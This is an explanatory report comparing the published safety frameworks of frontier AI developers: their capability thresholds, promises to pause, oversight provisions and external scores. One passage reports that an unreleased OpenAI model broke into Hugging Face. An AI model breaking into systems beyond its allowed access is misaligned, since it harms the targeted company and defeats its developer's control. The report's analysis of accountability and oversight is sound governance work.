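# Comparing the safety frameworks and safety resources of frontier AI developers

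## What is compared, and what accountability requires

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many of them have published documents on how they intend to keep those models from causing severe harm, for instance by helping someone to build a biological weapon. They usually disclose only a little about the staff, money and computing power they devote to that work. Researchers, campaign groups, journalists and regulators compare these disclosures across companies, partly to find out which companies do better and partly in the hope that those that do badly will face consequences.

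### Frontier developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. No fixed threshold defines the group. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international expert report, defines frontier AI by what models can do and sets no minimum for their size or training compute (compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models). A company can therefore drop out of the group if its rivals' models improve and its own do not. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the companies most often named as frontier developers.

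A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which the company applies safeguards it specified beforehand if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold in some area of risk. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

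Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version), a digest by METR, a research non-profit that works on frontier model safety, reproduces the framework's wording.

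When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which is a report on the model's tests and safeguards. An outsider would look there to see how an OpenAI model did on the biology tests and which protections OpenAI then put in place. OpenAI sets the rule in advance in its framework, then reports in the card how it applied the rule to that model.

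By their own account, companies do act on such rules. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put enhanced safeguards on new models in 2025. None of the three had shown that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they added the safeguards because their pre-release tests could not rule it out.

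### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind also had a framework by May 2024, when governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul.

On the first day of that summit, 21 May, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

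*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four describe what a framework should do. Signatories commit to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They will also explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model exceeds one. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which on paper rules out thresholds too vague to assess.

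The other four paragraphs cover implementation. Signatories commit to keep investing in their ability to meet the commitments, to adhere to them, and to assign "sufficient resources" to doing so. They also commit to be publicly transparent about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Finally, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

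Four more companies signed later, making twenty. According to METR, twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining eight signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and the other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing similar. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework. A comparison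 of frameworks therefore leaves out some serious developers because they haven't published one, and an outsider might want to know that.

Frameworks also change, so a grade for one means little without the version and date. METR's *Published company policies* shows Anthropic's policy moving from version 1.0 in 2023 to version 3.0 in February 2026, and then to version 3.4. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a campaign group, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

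### Accountability as a relation

When the Seoul commitments came out, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Judging a company is different from holding it to account, but the difference is easy to overlook because "accountability" is such an appealing word.

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, set out to give the word a narrow enough sense that one could check whether accountability exists in a given case. He was writing about the institutions of the European Union. Accountability, for him, is a relation between two parties, and his seven elements come down to five parts:

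1. An actor, whose conduct is in question. For present purposes this is the company as a whole. Outsiders can seldom tell who inside an organisation took a decision, and Bovens observes that forums often get round this by addressing the organisation itself.
2. A forum, meaning some specific person or body to whom the actor answers, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist.
3. A duty on the actor to explain and justify its conduct. The duty can be informal or even self-imposed, but the actor has to feel bound by it and cannot just offer whatever account it likes.
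4. A judgement by the forum, which must also be able to put questions.
5. A possible consequence for the actor, anything from a fine to bad publicity.

A company is externally accountable when outsiders can question it, judge it and make it face consequences.

Scholars dispute whether the fifth part, the possibility of a sanction, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that an actor who can't be sanctioned is only providing information. The sanction need not be imposed, so an actor can be fully accountable without ever suffering one. If an AI company publishes a safety framework and answers its critics but faces no possible sanction, the first view counts it as accountable, while Bovens's counts it as transparent, which is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

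Bovens's account is less strict in other respects. The forum needs no prior authority over the actor; courts, for example, do not appoint the officials they judge. It also need not impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman who exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can, and it reads the ombudsman's reports. A campaign group that grades AI companies could be a forum in the same way, if somebody with power over the companies notices its grades. But Bovens calls it an open empirical question whether interest groups and public panels amount to full accountability, because they often lack the means to judge and to sanction.

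The Seoul commitments contain only two of the five parts of accountability, actors and a self-imposed duty. They name no particular forum. Signatories owe transparency to the public and fuller information to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments give nobody a right to ask questions and set no consequence for a breach. One of the three headings declares that organisations are accountable, but the only paragraph under it covers *internal* accountability, meaning how a company assigns roles and resources. Legislators in California and the European Union have since supplied some of what is missing.

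Where does comparison come in? Mostly at the fourth part, the judgement. Take two invented companies, Harrow and Pell. Both write in their frameworks that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. Harrow adds that it will hold back any such model until outside testers have spent a month trying to get round the safeguards and failed. Pell adds that it may consult outside testers where appropriate. A journalist who reads only Pell's framework cannot tell whether this is lax or simply the most that anyone can promise in a young field. With Harrow's framework next to it she can at least ask Pell why it does not promise the same. Stelling and colleagues make the general point: one company's commitment is evidence against another's claim that such a commitment is impractical or premature. (It is only evidence. Harrow has so far promised to hold a model back,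 and nobody has watched it do so.)

Suppose both companies now release a model. Harrow publishes a system card with the testers' results, and Pell publishes no card. Pell may have run the tests and found nothing, run them and found something alarming, or not run them at all. The journalist can give Pell a lower score for not publishing a card, and that may well be fair, but the score then measures disclosure, and her readers learn little about which model is more dangerous.

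Suppose, finally, that Pell admits it ran no tests, and the journalist publishes this. Pell's customers and engineers stay, no regulator has the power to act, and Pell's next framework repeats the sentence about consulting testers "where appropriate". Pell has given an account and the journalist has judged it, but Pell has no reason to act on that judgement. A single reader could change that, such as a hospital group that buys Pell's model and requires outside testing in its next contract.

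Missing information has already undermined one attempt at comparison. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme, launched a reporting framework in February 2025, and 24 organisations submitted reports on how they manage AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the hundred largest companies disclose, reports that reviewers found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify. A second version of the framework, from May 2026, is better, but a company can still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

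Bovens gives a more encouraging example in a footnote. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports online, with benchmarks, so that parents, journalists and local councils can compare a school with others nearby. He found little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained because of the reports, but head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. Comparison seems to have produced the third part of the relation, the felt duty, without much sign of the fifth. The parallel with AI companies is loose, because the inspectors reported on schools they had inspected, whereas readers of safety frameworks have only what the companies chose to write.

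### Promise, resources and conduct

AI companies can be compared on what they promise, what resources they give to safety work, and what they do. Their promises are mainly in their frameworks. Their resourcing is the staff, money and compute assigned to safety work. Their actions include whether they run tests, whether they release a model or hold it back, and whether they publish the cards they said they would publish. The Seoul signatories made commitments in all three areas when they promised to write frameworks, resource them sufficiently and adhere to them. People often speak of a company's "safety record" or "safety performance" as if the three were one quantity.

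A company's safety framework can differ from its actual practice. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Someone grading only the framework would have given xAI credit for the commitment. Conversely, a company with careful internal practice and a sparse framework will get a lower grade than it deserves. Stelling and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), who looked at more than frameworks, found a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice across the industry.

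Good conduct doesn't prove that a company has made good commitments either. Since the central commitments are conditional, a company whose models have never come near a threshold has had no occasion to break them. A company may also have stopped doing something it once did. In 2022, Anthropic described how it had people probe its models for unforeseen dangers. Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether to credit this work if the current framework did not mention it, since it might have been an experiment that Anthropic later dropped. They decided to grade only the frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a system card may record only what happened at one point in time.

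Safety resources are even harder to compare. The Seoul text calls for "sufficient resources" but specifies no amount, unit or test of sufficiency, so outsiders cannot tell whether a signatory has met that commitment. Any figure a company does give is likely to be a self-report that no outsider has checked. Even an accurate figure may not show how much influence a safety team has, because a large team's excellent research may never reach the people who decide on releases, while a small team may hold a veto. Writing an ambitious framework takes very little money and staff time compared with carrying it out.

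A company's promises, spending and conduct are probably related, because a company whose leaders worry about severe risks is likely to promise more, spend more and behave better than one whose leaders don't. Stelling and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they acknowledge, when they suggest that better frameworks could mean a substantial gain in safety. They also note that this assumption could be undermined because public marks give companies a reason to make strong commitments for the sake of reputation. The more attention people pay to marks for frameworks, the less reliably a good mark may indicate good conduct.

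Developers' rankings can depend on what is assessed. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, also gives Google DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project assessed. They counted explicit commitments, and Meta's framework has more of them on how a model might lead to a catastrophe and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind more often left itself discretion. Other assessments also consider safety research and model cards.

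## What the published frameworks commit each company to

A score like Meta's 21% summarises somebody's reading of a document. An outsider who wants to check the score has to find out which version of the document is in force and then read it.

### Which texts are in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. This is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026, so another may soon replace it.

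OpenAI has revised its framework less often. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in April 2025. OpenAI announced further changes in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a rewrite under way, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that the company "will evolve" the framework, and gives neither a new text nor a date. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 post on the framework. OpenAI's *Safety*, the company's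 list of safety posts, shows no new version among its entries from 7 October to 9 November. Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force.

OpenAI has meanwhile adopted rules outside its framework, which a comparison of the frameworks alone would miss. Since August it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within thirty minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

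The wording below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from METR's December 2025 digest, which quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR had earlier listed xAI's framework as a draft. The Future of Life Institute recorded updates at all three companies by summer 2026, so some of this wording may be out of date.

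### Seven questions for five companies

In the table, "METR ticks" means that METR found a passage of that kind in the company's framework.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Meta, as of December 2025 | xAI, as of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI "in high-stakes settings"; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; "Harmful Manipulation"; machine-learning research; misalignment | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | "malicious use and loss of control" |
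| What triggers a safeguard? | A capability threshold, such as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make such weapons | "High" or "Critical" capability, on test results and "holistic judgment" | A "Critical Capability Level", where an unmitigated model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario | "quantitative thresholds" that xAI "may utilize" |
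| What must then happen? | Anthropic keeps up or extends its protections and reports on the risk; it promises delay only in scenarios that depend on competitors | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | METR ticks safeguards, halting deployment and halting development | If Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development" | METR ticks safeguards and halting deployment, but not halting development |
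| Who decides, and who can override? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination"; board and trust must approve some cases | Leadership can "approve or reject" an internal group's advice; a board committee oversees | METR ticks "accountability" | METR ticks "accountability" | METR ticks "accountability" |
| Does it reach internal use? | Yes, at least for models doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Yes, including "significant agents deployed only internally" | METR ticks halting development, which can apply before release | The promise to stop development can apply before release | METR ticks no condition for halting development |
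| Do outsiders review? | They must if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or if the trust asks | "when available and feasible" | Same "accountability" tick | Same "accountability" tick | Same "accountability" tick |
| How may the text change? | Board approves "in consultation with the LTBT" (the trust); Anthropic publishes a changelog | OpenAI reviews its risk categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information" | METR ticks an update provision | METR ticks an update provision | METR ticks an update provision |

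The frameworks cover different risks. Anthropic now has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks but leaves out persuasion, which Google DeepMind covers as harmful manipulation. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It judged that persuasion did not fit its criteria and handles it through other policies, such as a ban on using its products to manipulate political views.

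The companies' thresholds for biological weapons look similar, but they measure the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These three baselines stay fixed as the technology spreads. Meta, however, asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On the natural reading of that phrase, Meta's model would not qualify if a rival had already released an equally helpful one, so the same capability might not meet the threshold.

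Anthropic's most consequential threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, because a model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses that threshold. A model can cross it in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with automated research. Anthropic means by this twice the rate of progress that it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

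Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would multiply effective scale by 81 in a year, rather than by 18. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

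Management makes the decisions at both companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what other developers are doing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can reject.

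Anthropic's provisions for outside review are more detailed than OpenAI's, but the conditions that make review compulsory are narrow. The report must cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic must have removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. A heavily cut report on a less capable model needs no outside review unless the trust asks for one. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but not on whether the results were safe. OpenAI commits only to working with outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

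### How the texts have changed

Anthropic's changelog records changes in both directions. Version 2.0 (October 2024) lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It also dropped some numerical requirements, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities in testing. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reached the current one. Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant dangers came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and very little from stolen models.

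Some of the 2026 revisions gave outsiders more oversight or information. In April, Anthropic let the trust request an external review and veto the choice of reviewers. In July, it began requiring a public notice wherever it redacts a report. But the July revision also reduced the number of employees who must see an unredacted report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold for automated research twice since version 3.0. The original wording could mean either that AI progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), and version 3.1 specified progress. Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which AI tools speed research up dramatically but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the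 threshold, because the trend might simply continue. The decision is defensible, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the work of building its successors without triggering the company's strictest commitments.

OpenAI's version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, saying they had played no part in its work. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of five topics for further research, which have no thresholds of their own, and made AI self-improvement one of the three fully tracked risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, disagrees. It finds the new text better organised and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but argues that the framework "isn't much of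 a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The definition partly supports this criticism, since the advisory group decides case by case whether the remaining risk is small enough.

### METR's common elements

Readers who want a quicker overview can start with METR's digest, which breaks the frameworks into nine elements. These are capability thresholds, security for model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and a procedure for updates. For each element, METR lists the companies whose frameworks include it and quotes the passages next to the matching rules from California and the European Union.

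All twelve frameworks contain deployment safeguards, accountability measures and an update procedure. Eight contain a condition for halting development, and seven contain a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. METR marks which of nine elements each framework contains but doesn't total them by company. Adding up the marks gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft nine each, Amazon eight, xAI six and Cohere four.

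METR's method is useful for finding gaps. Amazon and xAI had no condition for halting development, and since eight other companies did, it is fair to ask them why. The method is much less useful for distinguishing the six companies with full marks, and METR warns that some policies differ substantially. METR counts accountability as present if a company expresses an intention to set up oversight, so a legal duty and a vague hope can receive the same credit. Similarly, OpenAI and xAI both get credit for thresholds, although OpenAI describes specific capabilities and the response to each, while xAI says it "may utilize" thresholds.

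### The promise to pause

METR's fifth element is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put appropriate safeguards in place. Of the five companies in the table, all but xAI were marked as having this commitment in December 2025.

Anthropic's tick is based on version 2.2 of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, and that description doesn't mention competitors.

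Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and in version 3.4 that appendix contains the only promises to delay. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
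- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

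Suppose Harrow, one of the invented companies from earlier, adopts this text. It builds a model that could replace its whole research staff, but it cannot yet show that the model is safe. Pell is two months behind and takes few precautions. Because Harrow has no clear lead and Pell is not careful, Harrow has made no promise to delay. Yet a close race against a careless rival is when outsiders would most want to know that somebody will stop.

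Both promises also apply only to highly capable models. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but could not automate research, would not trigger either. Anthropic does plan to keep strong protections on such a model, and it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is true of any company, with or without a policy.

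METR would probably still give Anthropic the tick, because version 3.4 commits the company to halting development under stated conditions, which roughly meets the definition. The row in the table might be the same as it was before the rewrite.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it expects to achieve alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new measures in version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more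 transparent and accountable.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more critical. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the panel includes prominent researchers who were already very worried about advanced AI. Their concern may explain the tone, but anyone can check the change in Anthropic's wording.

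Anthropic's argument has some merit. A promise to stop regardless of what other developers do achieves little if nobody expects the company to keep it, and a company that writes its own policy can rewrite it under pressure. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if each makes its pause depend on the rest, none of them has to stop first.

Anthropic's new text makes a weaker promise but requires the company to explain more. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months. If it goes ahead partly because others would impose similar risks anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how far the comparison influenced its decision. In Bovens's terms, the duty to explain has grown, but judgement has become harder. Under the old text, an outsider had to work out whether Anthropic had trained or deployed a dangerous model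 without adequate safeguards, which was already difficult because Anthropic decided what was adequate. Under the new one, the outsider must also work out what Anthropic believed about its lead.

OpenAI's promise has a different shape. In its first version, OpenAI (2023) restricted deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. In version 2, the instruction for any model at the Critical level is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls when the halt ends. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far, yet Astra got there with version 2 apparently still in place. (*Path to Astra* has its own section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require.)

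Under its framework, OpenAI also "could adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

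The two companies put the burden of proof in opposite places. OpenAI's requirements hold unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or behaving well. OpenAI's text is therefore stricter when companies know little about their rivals, which is surely the usual case. Its weakness is that once a rival has released something dangerous, OpenAI need only stay more protective than that rival, whose safeguards may be very weak.

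Meta's wording in December 2025 was the plainest of the five. Meta would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. METR was still quoting that sentence about seven months before the reviewers' complaint, so the weakening they describe presumably came in a later text. Even this commitment was limited by Meta's narrow threshold, which required a model to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Google DeepMind is also on the reviewers' list, and METR had credited it too with a commitment to halt development. xAI is not on the list, but METR had found no promise to halt development that xAI could have weakened.

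### Voluntary and compliance documents

A comparison has to name both the document and its version, because some companies now have two documents. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes similar commitments for its signatories. Anthropic meets such requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary document about the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, without the specific thresholds in the California law.

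OpenAI published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it explains how the company's practices fit the rules in California and the EU, while the voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. A researcher who reads only the Preparedness Framework would therefore conclude that OpenAI does not cover manipulation.

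The rules can also require things that a voluntary framework lacks. The EU code, as METR quotes it, requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's voluntary framework has only two cybersecurity levels, and Astra has reached the upper one, so no higher level remains. Someone comparing this framework with another company's compliance document might mistake a difference between the types of document for a difference between the companies.

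Companies may also come to treat their voluntary and compliance texts differently. A company can cut commitments from its voluntary text whenever its board agrees, as Anthropic did with the promise to pause, while the law sets a minimum for the compliance text. But a company that writes only what the law requires may leave out its more ambitious plans, because it must comply with anything it puts in a legally required framework. Readers therefore need both documents to see everything a company has promised.

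### Developers without a framework

Mistral, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba still had no published framework in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments either, but Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, have made their own commitments. METR lists a Carnegie article on how China's AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul ones. Any of the four companies may have published a framework since. METR's earlier list had NVIDIA among the signatories without a framework, and NVIDIA had published one by December 2025.

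Mistral, explaining why it does things differently, told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open-source work. Mistral releases its models' weights, so businesses can decide how to deploy the models and build in whatever controls they need. It also said that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

A developer that has released a model's weights cannot monitor every user, so a comparison shouldn't mark it down for not promising to. That is a weaker reason for having no framework, because a framework also covers what a developer will test before release and which results would make it withhold the weights. OpenAI, for instance, treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a fresh assessment. If anything, the decision to release weights matters more for an open developer, because it cannot recall them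 once people have downloaded them.

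## Scoring frameworks against fixed criteria

Stelling and colleagues score each of twelve frameworks as a percentage, giving partial credit where METR gives only a tick. Their study is part of a series of ratings by SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. The percentages depend on a good deal of judgement, though they look more exact than ticks.

### From a sentence to a percentage

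Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, how it would discover new ones, and how it thinks each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it is near the limit.
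- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards, and checks that they keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, and who audits.

Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has stated its risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept), at least in words. Meta scored 75% on this for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

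The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the matter, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 50% if it gives a decent account with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard the scorers can imagine. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will".

The scorers then combine the criteria by weight. OpenAI's score for risk identification shows how. OpenAI got 75% for covering the known risks and 50% for explaining what it left out, which average 62.5%, and this group of criteria has a weight of 40%. It got nothing for looking for unknown risks (weight 20%) and 18% for modelling how risks turn into harm (weight 40%):

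0.40 × 62.5 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 18 ≈ 32%

The four dimensions count equally, so OpenAI's total is the average of 32, 28, 38 and 35, or 33%.

One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. The team also published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, with the passages each score was based on, so readers can check the scores. But the reviewers started from the initial scores, so the study cannot show how often two people scoring independently would agree.

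### The results

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
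| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

Companies did best on having a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Only one of the 780 scores was 100%, which Anthropic got for saying how often it would test its models, in terms of both time and growth in compute.

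On three criteria, every company scored zero. None promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, none expressed its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none justified departing from the tolerances that other industries use. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company set a firm numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

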